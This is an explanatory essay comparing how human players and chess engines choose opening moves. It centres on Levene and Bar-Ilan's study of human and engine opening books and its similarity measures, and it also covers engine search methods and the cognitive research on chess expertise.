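# Do machines that choose like people reason like people? The evidence from chess openings

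## What would it mean for a person and a machine to share a heuristic?

Human chess players and chess programs often choose the same move in the same position, especially at the start of a game. A grandmaster playing white might open by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, written 1.e4. The grandmaster plays it without calculating, from years of habit and study, and knows the positions that follow. A chess program, or engine, might also open with 1.e4, either because it found the move in a stored table or because it compared millions of possible continuations and rated 1.e4 highest. A spectator who sees only the boards cannot tell which process produced the move.

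People and chess engines often favor the same opening moves. In *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, Levene and Bar-Ilan (2006) counted first moves in large collections of human and engine games, and 1.e4 was the most common in both, at about 44% of games. People and engines may share heuristics, or rules of thumb, but matching moves don't establish this because very different procedures can produce the same move. Psychologists and programmers also mean different things by "heuristic".

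### Openings, ratings and opening books

The opening is the first phase of a chess game, in which both sides bring out their pieces, fight for the central squares and move their kings out of danger. White can start in 20 ways and Black can answer each of them in 20, and after three moves by each side there are close to 120 million possible sequences. Players use a tiny fraction of these. Over centuries, analysts have sorted sound lines from unsound ones in a body of published work called opening theory, and reference works name more than 1,300 openings and variations. According to Levene and Bar-Ilan, experts commonly play their first 15 moves or so from memory.

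Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column (a to h) and a number for its row (1 to 8). A capital letter stands for the piece, such as N for a knight or B for a bishop, and pawn moves have no piece letter. So "1.Nf3" means White's first move is a knight to f3. In "1.e4 c5", White moves the king's pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to c5, which is the Sicilian Defence.

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player's rating rises after wins and falls after losses, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. A player rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a player rated B, so someone 200 points ahead should score about 76%. A grandmaster must have reached 2,500 at some point. Stockfish 12, a leading engine of 2020, had an estimated rating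 above 3,200. But ratings are comparable only within a pool of players who play each other, and engines mostly play engines. Online ratings have the same problem. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strong player with an official rating of 2,300 who might have a rating of 2,800 in very fast online games.

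Engines usually score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +30 means White is better by about a third of a pawn. A knight or bishop is traditionally worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

An opening book is a stored table of early positions and moves that a player or engine follows without calculating. Engine books often cover the first 10 or 12 moves, and once the game leaves the book, the engine has to calculate its own moves. Levene and Bar-Ilan report that a prototype of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a game in 1995 after it made a crucial mistake just as it left its book.

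### Two meanings of "heuristic"

In psychology, a heuristic is a shortcut for picking a good enough option without full calculation. People have limited time and memory, so they rely on rules that work well in familiar surroundings. One research tradition breaks a heuristic into rules for how to look for options, when to stop looking, and how to choose among those found. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) applies this scheme to a heuristic called "take the first". An experienced player lets options come to mind, and those that best fit the position come earliest. The player stops after three or four and usually plays the first.

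For a programmer, a heuristic is a rule that guides a search or scores a position, such as "examine captures before quiet moves" or "a rook is worth five pawns". *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) defines heuristic search as a class of methods that estimate how good positions are, so that the program needs to build only part of the tree of possible continuations.

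A person and an engine can use the same advice for different purposes. A club player may use "control the centre" to settle on a move at once, instead of calculating. An engine of 2005 might contain that advice as a bonus of a few centipawns for a pawn on e4, which it adds to dozens of others in millions of positions several moves ahead. There, the advice makes an enormous calculation workable. Someone who says that the two share a heuristic may be making the fairly weak claim that both use the same advice, or the stronger claim that both use it for the same purpose.

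The stronger claim is not absurd, because a programmer's heuristic can also serve as a model of a person. Kuperwajs and colleagues model how people play 4-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe with a 4-by-9 board and about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. Their model counts the patterns that lead toward four in a row, weights them and adds them up. It then extends whichever line of play looks best so far and abandons low-scoring branches. These methods all come from game-playing software. To make the play human-like, the researchers added random noise and had the model ignore some patterns at random before each move. Once fitted to individual players, the model predicted their moves accurately, and the fits indicated that experts plan further ahead and miss fewer patterns.

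### How people choose a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Strong and weak players considered about the same number of moves and looked about as far ahead, but the masters started from better candidate moves. The players differed strikingly only when de Groot showed them a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory.

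Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After five seconds with a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When they scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", as single units. If short-term memory holds about five chunks and each contains four or five pieces, a master can retain 20 pieces or more.

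Three players is a very small sample, but later work supports the main finding. *Expert Chess Memory* revisited the experiment with new equipment and found the same pauses of about two seconds between chunks, although its masters used much larger chunks. To explain these larger chunks, the psychologist Fernand Gobet and Simon proposed that experts also store templates, which have a fixed core of pieces and some parts that vary from game to game. Even beginners seem to rely on stored patterns. In *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, Petrova (2026) reports that among 51 student novices, memory for real positions explained 35% of the differences in playing strength, while tests of general planning did not predict strength. The players' ratings were estimated from a short puzzle test, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

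Stored patterns affect which move a player chooses because the player associates them with particular moves. The grandmaster Vincent Keymer told the newspaper *Die Zeit* in 2023 that in a familiar position "my feeling tells me what to do". In Gobet's account, recognition and calculation alternate: a pattern suggests a move, the player imagines the resulting position, and that position brings further patterns to mind.

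Medvegy and colleagues tested the quality of the first moves that come to mind by giving 34 players four positions each. For each position, the players had 15 seconds to write down a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four more minutes to calculate and make a final choice. They produced 3.11 candidates on average. The ten masters' first candidates were better than their second and third, and the extra four minutes did not improve their choices, though weaker players did benefit from the time. Raab and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 92 players of lower strength, who named 2.2 candidates on average. Their first idea was not reliably better than their later ones, and they kept it as their final choice in only 37.3% of cases. Raab and colleagues still count this as use of "take the first", which seems generous given how low that rate is. On this evidence, the heuristic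 may describe masters, but it describes ordinary tournament players poorly.

Experts also calculate. Kuperwajs and colleagues point to experiments in which players had to move under time pressure or while counting backwards, which was meant to disrupt calculation but not recognition. Experts' play suffered more than novices'. This seems to conflict with the finding that masters lost nothing when they had only 15 seconds, though ten masters and four positions are too few to settle the matter. Further evidence of calculation comes from 12.5 million online games, in which players spent more time on positions where thinking ahead was more useful, and stronger players did this more. Psychologists still disagree about how much of chess skill is recognition and how much is search. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess, so anyone who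 compares an engine's procedure with a person's knows only the engine's in detail.

### How four kinds of program choose a move

Chess programs differ from each other about as much as they differ from people. The strongest engines of 2005 combined a deep search with an evaluation function that programmers had written by hand. Outside its opening book, such an engine tries its possible moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions by adding up material and smaller terms for things like pawn structure and king safety. It then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, so a move is worth only what the opponent's best reply leaves. This procedure is called minimax. A typical position has more than 30 legal moves, so the tree soon becomes unmanageable, and engines cut it down with a method called alpha-beta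 pruning. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees it +20 centipawns, then finds that one reply to another move leaves it at −50. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies cannot raise that move's value. Even with such savings, Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish still searches broadly this way, but since 2020 a small neural network, whose weights come from training, has supplied scores in place of hand-written rules.

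AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero learn by self-play, training only on games against themselves. A neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result. Both are worthless at first, but training moves the estimates towards the actual results and the policy towards the moves that a search explored most. At each step, this search, called Monte Carlo tree search, follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate from the lines already explored through that move, and U is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as the search returns to the same move. The search therefore spends most of its effort on promising moves but occasionally checks a neglected one. The program then plays the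 move that the search visited most.

An imitation network can have the same design but is trained to predict human moves. Its training data are positions from human games, each paired with the move the player made, and training raises the probability of that move whether it was good or bad. The best-known example is Maia, a modified version of AlphaZero that its developers trained on human games at different skill levels. Maia can predict what a mid-level player would do, while other engines search for the strongest move. It needs no search because it can play the move with the highest probability.

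A general language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained largely to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes chess game records, opening manuals and forum discussions. If a user enters "1.e4 c5 2.", a likely continuation is "Nf3", the usual move in the Sicilian Defence. The model has no built-in board, list of legal moves or search, so it can have these only to the extent that it learned them in training. Recent models can also write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which allows something like calculation in words.

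### Same move, same process?

All of these programs might open with 1.e4, and each would then agree with the grandmaster. Agreement means that a person and a machine make the same choice, or a similar spread of choices, in the same situation. Shared reasoning means that they also reach their choices by relevantly similar steps, using similar information.

Cognitive scientists' standard vocabulary for this difference comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A grandmaster and an engine match at the computational level, since both try to win the same game under the same rules,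 but they differ at the implementational level. Whether they share a heuristic is a question about the algorithmic level.

*The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) treats the scheme of levels used by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn as parallel to Marr's. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a commentary in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains that strong equivalence requires the programs themselves to match, although the hardware may differ. The distinction applies even to two copies of the same chess engine. If one takes 1.e4 from its opening book and the other has no book and finds 1.e4 by search, they choose the same move but have no steps in common.

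No one thinks a grandmaster runs alpha-beta pruning over millions of positions, so full strong equivalence is too strict a standard here. A person and an engine could still share part of a procedure. For instance, both might weigh king safety or discard unpromising moves early, but differ in nearly everything else. Shared reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim about it is useful only if it specifies which part is shared.

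To find such overlaps, researchers need to look past the final choice. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, covers evidence on whether problems that take a model more steps also take people more time (relative complexity), whether the two make errors in the same places, and whether they pass through the same intermediate states. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, however, argues that no such evidence can decide between rival models of the mind unless the kinds of state in a model correspond to kinds of brain state.

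When a grandmaster and an engine both play 1.e4, shared reasoning is only one possible explanation. Both might prefer the move because it helps control the centre early, for example. A second explanation is a common source, where one side copied the other or both copied the same record. If a programmer fills an opening book from grandmaster games, the engine can agree with grandmasters without evaluating any moves, and players who prepare with engines copy in the opposite direction. A third is convergence, where few options work well, so different methods lead to the same ones. Two people who add up the same column of figures should get the same total, even if one uses a pencil and the other a calculator.

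These explanations can be true at the same time, and can account for different parts of the same agreement. Convergence may well explain why grandmasters and engines both avoid 1.g4, which weakens White's position for little in return. It is less obvious that convergence could explain a preference for 1.e4 over 1.d4, since both moves are sound and strong players have long used both.

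## How closely do human and engine opening choices agree?

In a study published in *The Computer Journal* in September 2007, Levene and Bar-Ilan asked whether the opening books that engines use against each other are "comparable" to those that people use against each other. They compared two large collections of games at 26 positions and reported a strong association on average. The agreement is real but varies a great deal between positions, and the averages are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance alone would produce.

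### The games and the positions

The human games came from Powerbook 2005, a collection of 1,011,611 tournament games sold by the chess software company ChessBase. The engine games came from Comp2005, which contains 277,288 games that about 2,000 engines played between 2000 and September 2005, with at least 30 minutes per engine per game. Walter Eigenmann, a Swiss collector of computer chess games, gathered them from many testers. For each position, Levene and Bar-Ilan recorded which moves occurred, in how many games, and how well each move scored.

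The two collections that Levene and Bar-Ilan call opening books are statistics about finished games. The engines in Comp2005 did not have to consult it, and a move in it might come from the engine's own book, from calculation, or from a tester who set up the position in advance.

One of the 26 positions was the start of the game. The other 25 came from a test set called Nunn2, in which the opening is nearly over. ChessBase's *Nunn Match* explains the purpose of such sets. Opening books decided many games between engines, and some books contained lines aimed at a particular rival. The grandmaster John Nunn therefore selected ten positions from which two engines could play each other without their books, once with each colour. Nunn2 is a later and larger set of the same kind. (It may not be Nunn's own. When Richardson, in *Nunn2 Test 20 or 25 Positions ?*, asked a computer-chess forum about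 its size, members replied that Nunn recognised only a 20-position version.)

Levene and Bar-Ilan chose Nunn2 because its positions come from varied openings and each offers several reasonable moves, so humans and engines are less likely to agree just because there is only one good move. The set does not fully avoid this problem, since top engines nearly always began with the same moves in some of the older test positions, according to ChessBase's *test your engines the silver openings suite*.

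### Three measures, worked on the first move

Levene and Bar-Ilan illustrate their measures with the ten most common first moves in each collection:

| First move | Human rank | Share of human games | Engine rank | Share of engine games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4 | 1 | 44.41% | 1 | 44.44% |
| d4 | 2 | 35.74% | 2 | 38.01% |
| Nf3 | 3 | 10.24% | 3 | 7.53% |
| c4 | 4 | 7.76% | 4 | 7.24% |
| g3 | 5 | 1.00% | 5 | 1.21% |
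| b3 | 6 | 0.32% | 7 | 0.41% |
| f4 | 7 | 0.27% | 8 | 0.34% |
| Nc3 | 8 | 0.14% | 6 | 0.52% |
| b4 | 9 | 0.07% | not in top ten | – |
| d3 | 10 | 0.04% | 10 | 0.12% |
| e3 | not in top ten | – | 9 | 0.18% |

The simplest measure is overlap, the number of moves on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Here nine of the 11 moves are on both lists, so the overlap is 0.818. Overlap ignores popularity, so a move people play in half their games counts the same as one they play in one game in a thousand.

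The M-measure compares the order of the moves. Each move gets the value 1/rank on each list, so first place is worth 1, second place 1/2 and tenth place 1/10. A move that is missing from a list gets the rank just after the last one, which is 11 here. The measure adds up the differences between the two values of each move, divides the sum by a maximum, and subtracts the result from 1:

M = 1 − (sum of |1/rank₁ − 1/rank₂|) / maximum

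In the example, e4, d4, Nf3, c4, g3 and d3 have the same rank on both lists, so their differences are zero. The other differences are 0.024 for b3, 0.018 for f4, 0.042 for Nc3, and 0.020 each for b4 and e3, which add up to 0.124. The maximum is 4.040, so M is 1 − 0.124/4.040, or 0.969.

This measure comes from research on web search. Bar-Ilan, Mat-Hassan and Levene, in *Methods for comparing rankings of search engine results*, designed it to give most weight to the top results, since few users look further down. Two lists of ten score 0.996 if they differ only in their last item, but 0.55 if they differ only in their first. Two lists that share only their first two items, in the same order, still score 0.653.

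The last measure compares the shares of games. Levene and Bar-Ilan call it the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but they turn it round so that higher values mean more agreement, and "Jensen-Shannon similarity" is a clearer name. If p is a move's share of human games, q its share of engine games and m the average of the two, the formula is:

similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The measure is 1 when two collections have identical shares and 0 when they have no move in common. For the first-move example, it is 0.935. Most of the shortfall comes from 1.Nf3, which people play somewhat more often than engines, and 1.Nc3, which engines play more often.

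The M-measure and the Jensen-Shannon similarity can give very different results. Suppose people split 51 to 49 between two moves, and engines split 49 to 51. The shares are almost identical, so the Jensen-Shannon similarity stays close to 1. But the order of the two moves is reversed, so the M-measure falls a long way.

### The results

Over the 26 positions, Levene and Bar-Ilan found these values:

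| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-measure | 0.768 | 0.175 | 0.376 (positions 1 and 15) | 0.978 (position 21) |
| Jensen-Shannon similarity | 0.702 | 0.144 | 0.479 (position 15) | 1.000 (position 24) |
| Overlap | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.333 (positions 24 and 25) | 1.000 (position 26) |

Seven of the 26 positions have an M-measure above 0.9, and four are below 0.6. The starting position, number 26, is among the best matches, with an M-measure of 0.960 and a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.938 once all first moves are included. It is unusual because every game in both collections passes through it. Its figures are therefore based on more than a million human games, while the Nunn2 positions have 63 to 2,110 human games and 67 to 2,810 engine games each.

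The overlap of 1.000 at the starting position is an artefact. White has only 20 legal first moves, and in collections this large somebody has tried each of them. When Levene and Bar-Ilan cut the lists to ten moves for their example, the overlap for the same games fell to 0.818. Overlap therefore depends on how many games a collection holds and how many moves from each list are compared. The average of 0.605 still means that people and engines each tried a fair number of moves that the other group did not, though Levene and Bar-Ilan note that few of these were popular.

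An average Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.70 is compatible with quite different habits, although it sounds high. The square root in the formula makes the scale hard to read. In a position with two playable moves, for example, the similarity is about 0.70 if people choose the first move in 75% of games and engines choose it in 40%. Most readers would call that a considerable difference, since the two groups have different favourites. Real positions have more moves, and the same value can arise in other ways.

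All three measures also compare groups, so they do not show whether a particular person and a particular engine would choose the same move. The shares in the table imply that a randomly chosen human game and a randomly chosen engine game begin with the same move only about 35% of the time, compared with about 34% for two randomly chosen human games. The engines as a group are therefore as close to human players as human players are to each other, but any given pair of games will usually begin differently. A study of individual choices could produce quite different results, as could a study of error consistency, which measures whether people and machines make mistakes on the same cases.

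### How much agreement would chance produce?

Levene and Bar-Ilan describe the M-measure as running from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that two lists have no item in common, not that they are unrelated. Bar-Ilan and colleagues wrote that two lists of ten in opposite order would score 0, but they divide by a maximum of 4.03975, which is the sum for two lists with no shared items. Reversed lists of the same ten items score 0.19.

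Random orderings score higher still, with an expected M-measure of about 0.33. If two people shuffle the 20 legal first moves independently, each move is equally likely to have any rank on either list. The absolute difference between 1/rank₁ and 1/rank₂, averaged over all 400 pairs of ranks, is about 0.178. For 20 moves the expected sum is 3.555, against a maximum of 5.291, so the expected M-measure is 1 − 3.555/5.291. The actual value of 0.960 is far higher.

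We can do the same calculation for the other positions, because the published overlaps and maximums let us work out how many moves each list had. If every list kept its moves but their order were random, the expected M-measure would average about 0.31 over the 26 positions. The observed average of 0.768 is about two-thirds of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement, so people and engines clearly tend to prefer the same moves.

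In position 1, a variation of the Symmetrical English called the Hedgehog, people and engines agree on the order of moves no more than chance would predict. The figures fit one list of five moves and another of seven that includes all five. Random order would give such lists an M-measure of about 0.38 on average, and the actual value is 0.376. The Jensen-Shannon similarity is fairly high, at 0.729, which suggests that several moves are about equally popular and rank differently in the two lists. In lists this short, swapping the first and second moves lowers the M-measure by 0.32. Position 15 has the same M-measure, but its lists are longer and share fewer moves, so random order would give only about 0.22. There, people and engines agree slightly on the order, but disagree more about which moves to play and how often.

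This baseline takes the moves on the lists as given. The lists in the Nunn2 positions have at most 15 moves, less than half the usual number of legal moves, so sharing even half of them is more overlap than random legal play would produce. It is much less clear that this overlap is more than would result from both sides choosing sensible moves.

The study's biggest omission is a comparison of people with people. Levene and Bar-Ilan could have split the human games in half at random and computed the same measures. If the halves had scored 0.78 against each other on the M-measure, then the 0.768 for people against engines would mean that engines agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. If the halves had scored 0.97, engines would differ clearly from people. Levene and Bar-Ilan suggest comparing Powerbook 2005 with the 2006 edition to see how a book changes over time,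 which would have served a similar purpose.

*On the Weakenesses of Correlation Measures used for Search Engines' Results* (D'Alberto and Dasdan, 2011) found that two major search engines shared three or fewer results for more than 80% of queries, and argued that measures of order mean little when lists share so few results. Most of the chess lists share more than that, but the objection does apply to position 24, a King's Indian Defence, where the human list has three moves and the engine list has one.

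Position 24 also affects how closely the measures agree. Levene and Bar-Ilan drop moves with fewer than ten games when they compute the Jensen-Shannon similarity, which leaves a single move in each collection and automatically makes the similarity 1.000. Their introduction gives a correlation of just above 0.65 between the M-measure and the Jensen-Shannon similarity, but that figure excludes positions 1 and 24 as outliers. With all 26 positions, the correlation is 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.76. There is a case for excluding position 24, since the ten-game cutoff largely determined its similarity. The case is weaker for position 1, where the measures disagree because they measure different things.

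### The odd case of position 15

Position 15, from the Queen's Gambit Declined, has the lowest Jensen-Shannon similarity of any position, and Levene and Bar-Ilan single it out as anomalous. The human list has seven moves and the engine list has 12, and six moves appear in both. Levene and Bar-Ilan add that the variation is much more popular with computers, appearing in 1,022 engine games and 144 human ones. Relative to the size of the collections, it is about 26 times as common among engines.

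However, engines may not have preferred it. In *Computerschach*, Eigenmann (2007) describes a later edition of the engine collection as a mixture of games with the engines' default books, short books, preset openings and "Nunn series". If the 2005 edition had a similar mixture, some of its games began at the test positions because testers put them there. The counts fit this explanation, since the engine collection has more games than the human one at 13 of the 25 Nunn2 positions despite being only about a quarter of the size. In games that began this way, the engines would also have been calculating from the first move, so many of the "book" choices at these positions may not have come from a book.

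Levene and Bar-Ilan also write that humans "perform significantly better" than machines in position 15. Their figures are White's average scores, 57.4% in human games and 50.6% in engine games. But people played both sides of the human games, so White's higher score there means that Black did correspondingly worse. White's scores differ by more than this at four other positions, and at all four White did better in engine games. Averaged over all 26 positions, White scored 55.1% in human games and 55.8% in engine games, so the differences largely cancel out.

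The gap at position 15 could also be luck. Only 140 human games were left after rare moves were removed, so chance alone could shift White's score by six or seven percentage points either way. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) examined 17,400 games that a weakened Stockfish played against itself. The first move 1.d3 seemed to do worse than the rest, but new games did not confirm this. In their simulations of studies with 290 games per opening, the opening with the best results was truly the best of ten only about 44% of the time.

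Human results do differ from engine judgments, but usually only slightly. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated as almost exactly equal and that online players reached about 16 million times in one month. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that many positions consistently favoured one side in human play, typically by about two percentage points. An effect of that size would rarely be detectable in a couple of hundred games.

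### What Levene and Bar-Ilan claimed, and what came after

Levene and Bar-Ilan conclude that the two books are strongly associated but differ significantly. They suggest three practical uses: comparing the openings of two individual players, finding oddities in an opponent's book to exploit in a match, and adjusting one engine's evaluation function until its preferred moves resemble another's. They do not claim that people and engines reason alike, and in their abstract they limit the finding to choices made "when using a book".

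No one seems to have repeated the study on newer games. Games from the most obvious source, a long-running online tournament called the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), would be unsuitable because the organisers choose the openings. TCEC explains that engines left to themselves become repetitive. In one test of leading engines, 88 of 100 games fell into five of the standard opening codes. Two of the tournament's opening books also deliberately follow human preferences, so a comparison with human games would partly measure the organisers' taste.

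There is more evidence on how often engines agree with each other. rebel13.nl, a computer-chess site, reports a comparison of 135 engines on 8,238 positions, in which each engine looked only one move ahead so that the test would mainly reflect its evaluation function. Seemingly unrelated engines chose the same move in about 35 to 40% of positions, while Stockfish agreed with its version from a year earlier in about 74%. The testers treat 60 to 65% as a sign that one engine may derive from another. Chess Programming Wiki describes such tests as a way to screen for engines that need further investigation, since a high score can come from copied code or similar ideas.

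Engines can disagree even more sharply about openings. My TCEC Experience's *Season 18 bookless bonus* (2020) describes a match in which Leela and a special version of Stockfish each had to answer the same 13 first moves. They chose different replies to all 13. The sample was small, and this Stockfish took its moves from an online database with some randomness added, so the result is weak evidence of either program's judgment. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that there is a single "engine's choice".

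Two years before their study of opening books appeared in *The Computer Journal*, Levene and Bar-Ilan (2005) tested two leading engines, Fritz 8 and Junior 9, on the Nunn2 positions and the starting position. The engines calculated for 15 and 30 minutes and listed their five best moves. Levene and Bar-Ilan compared these lists with each other and with the five most common moves in the Powerbook. Each engine's choices differed substantially from the other's and from people's.

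The same researchers, using the same test set and similar measures, found that human and engine choices agreed closely in collected games but differed considerably when two engines calculated the moves. The studies are not perfectly comparable. The later one pooled about 2,000 engines, which smooths out individual quirks. A list of an engine's best moves also differs from a list of popular moves, because an engine may rank one move first and another third when their scores differ by only a few centipawns. Even so, if people and engines agreed because they judged positions in similar ways, some of that agreement should have remained when the engines judged the positions themselves.

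## Were the engines choosing, or repeating human moves?

Opening books were common in computer chess long before 2005. At the second World Computer Chess Championship in 1977, 14 of the 16 programs used them. If most of the engine moves that Levene and Bar-Ilan counted came from books of human games, their study largely compared human moves with copies of human moves.

This common-source explanation almost certainly accounts for some of the agreement. It is harder to say how much, partly because human players also copy each other and, increasingly, engines.

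### How programmers built a book around 2005

In the usual method, as Levene and Bar-Ilan describe it, a programmer starts with a large database of good human games, many of them recent. For each position, software records how often players chose each move, how those games ended, how strong the players were and how recently they played. It then combines these data into a score for the "goodness" of the move.

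IBM's Deep Blue had a hand-made opening book of about 4,000 positions, which the grandmaster Joel Benjamin fine-tuned for the 1997 match against Kasparov. The team also computed an "extended book" from 700,000 grandmaster games, covering several million positions. When the hand-made book had no move, Deep Blue looked up the position in the extended book and gave the recorded moves bonuses or penalties before searching. A bonus could be worth up to half a pawn, and if it was unusually large, Deep Blue played the move without searching. In the second game of the match, its first nine moves came from the hand-made book and the next eight from the extended book, so it played 17 moves before its first search.

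Hydra, a successor to Deep Blue in spirit, relied more on its own search. In *Innovative Opening-Book Handling*, its developers Donninger and Lorenz (2006) published the full formula for scoring moves from past games. They used only games in which both players were rated at least 2,500, and left out blitz, rapid, blindfold and internet games. A move earned 8 points for each win and 4 for each draw, plus 1 for each game after 1999 and 6 for each game by one of four aggressive players, among them Kasparov and Mikhail Tal. Hydra divided the total by the number of games and added a bonus for the move's share of all games from that position. Games between two players rated 2,700 or more counted nine times and earned a further bonus.

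A second formula sets how long Hydra thinks. If G is the number of games with the move, again counting top games nine times, Hydra multiplies its normal thinking time by:

10 / (3√G)

Suppose players have reached a position 200 times. They chose move A in 100 of those games, winning 40 and drawing 40, and 60 of the 100 were played after 1999. They chose move B in four games, all after 1999, winning three and drawing one. If none of the games involved top or especially aggressive players, A scores 6.9 and B about 8.1, so the rarer move scores higher. But Hydra spends only a third of its normal time before it plays A, and two-thirds more than normal before it plays B. Hydra adds the moves' scores to their values in its search, so it can still reject a move that human players liked.

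Commercial engines mostly relied on specialist book writers. According to Donninger and Lorenz, only three of these writers were well known, and their own ratings ranged from about 2,200 to 2,550. In interviews, the writers said they combined intuition, chess knowledge, test games between engines and statistics from past games. The statistics sometimes came from very few games. For one position in the French Defence, a commercial book for the engine Fritz listed three replies from a total of seven games, and the best-looking reply had scored half a point in two games. A bad move could also keep a good record after someone refuted it, because nobody played it again. Donninger and Lorenz complained that the books contained "too much rubbish" and made engines repeat the failures of weaker players.

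The small number of book writers also matters because, if many of the 2,000 engines in a collection of games used a few popular books, their games contain far fewer independent choices than the number of engines suggests. At the 2003 world championship in Graz, the same person had written the books for two contenders, Fritz and Brutus. Two other engines, Junior and Shredder, drew a game in which Shredder played only moves from its book.

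But a book move isn't necessarily a human move. Book writers looked for lines that beat other engines in test games, and some programs adjusted their books after their own wins and losses. For awari, a board game without large databases of past games, programmers had the engine build the book itself by searching deeply from early positions. So even with an exact count of book moves, we would not know how many came from people.

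### How much of the engine record was copied?

Levene and Bar-Ilan do not report what share of the engine moves came from books, and the game records alone cannot show it.

People and engines opened with 1.e4 in almost exactly the same share of games, and the shares for the other main moves were close too. An opening book that picks moves at random in proportion to their popularity among people would produce this pattern. An engine that calculates tends to make the same choice each time, so a group of calculating engines would match the human shares only if their different choices happened to add up to the same proportions. That is possible, but I think copying is a much more likely explanation here.

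Engines of the time could play openings reasonably well on their own. Donninger and Lorenz had Hydra play 72 games without an opening book against Shredder, which used a commercial one. Hydra won 27, lost 25 and drew 20. When Hydra used its statistics from human games, it won 37 of another 72, lost 20 and drew 15, which raised its score from 51% to 62% of the points. With so few games, luck could explain that improvement. Donninger and Lorenz don't report how often Hydra, without a book, found the moves that people usually play, which would have been more useful here than the score.

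Human influence could also reach an engine's calculation. Programmers wrote the evaluation functions of that period with help from strong players, who explained how they valued pieces, pawn structures and attacking chances. The Deep Blue team experimented with adjusting its evaluation function so that a shallow search would predict more grandmaster moves. An engine that gives a bonus for central pawns does more than look up a human move such as 1.e4, because it applies human advice to positions its programmer never saw. It shares something with the player, but only in the weak sense that both use the same advice.

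### How much do human players copy?

Human opening play is partly recall as well. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts’ Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, tried to measure how far memory carries players of different strengths. They took 76,562 games from 2008 and compared each with the tree of known opening moves in the program Fritz 12. They assumed that the player who first left the tree had known the line up to that point. The average depth, counting White's and Black's moves separately, rose steadily with rating:

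| Rating of the player who left known theory | Average depth in single moves |
|---|---|
| 1,600–1,799 | 14.26 |
| 1,800–1,999 | 15.58 |
| 2,000–2,199 | 16.71 |
| 2,200–2,399 | 18.01 |

Even the strongest group left the tree after about nine moves by each side, well short of the 15 or so that Levene and Bar-Ilan give for experts. The sample includes no players at grandmaster level, which may explain some of the difference.

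Chassy and Gobet estimate from these depths that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. This estimate is much less reliable than the measured depths because it depends heavily on how many replies a player prepares for. If the player learns one answer to each of three possible replies at every turn, the total is 98,410 moves. With two replies, it is 3,577.

The depths may also overstate how much players remember, because a player can find a known move by applying general principles. Chassy and Gobet accept this but think it is rare. They calculate that a player choosing at random among the moves a master might consider would follow an 18-move sequence about four times in 100,000. But that is the chance of following one particular sequence, and Fritz's tree contains many. Players who try to develop their pieces and control the centre will also match known moves much more often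 than random choice would. The study doesn't show how much of the first nine moves comes from memory and how much from judgment.

Memorised moves have to come from somewhere, and Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, studied how they spread. Their data cover 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 by players rated 2,000 or above. Their starting point is a model of blind copying, in which each player picks a random game from the previous year and repeats its move. The shares of the moves then stay the same on average. To test for more selective copying, the researchers gave each move a weight:

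weight = G × f(s) × exp(b₁w + b₂w₅₀ + b₃s₅₀)

Here G is the number of games with the move last year, s is the move's share of all games from that position, and w is its average result. Among the 50 highest-rated players, the move's average result is w₅₀ and its share is s₅₀. A move's expected share next year is its weight divided by the total weight of all the moves. Players favour moves that have been winning if b₁ is positive, and they follow the top 50 if b₂ or b₃ is positive. The function f can take four different values as a move becomes more common, and if it falls, players are avoiding popular moves.

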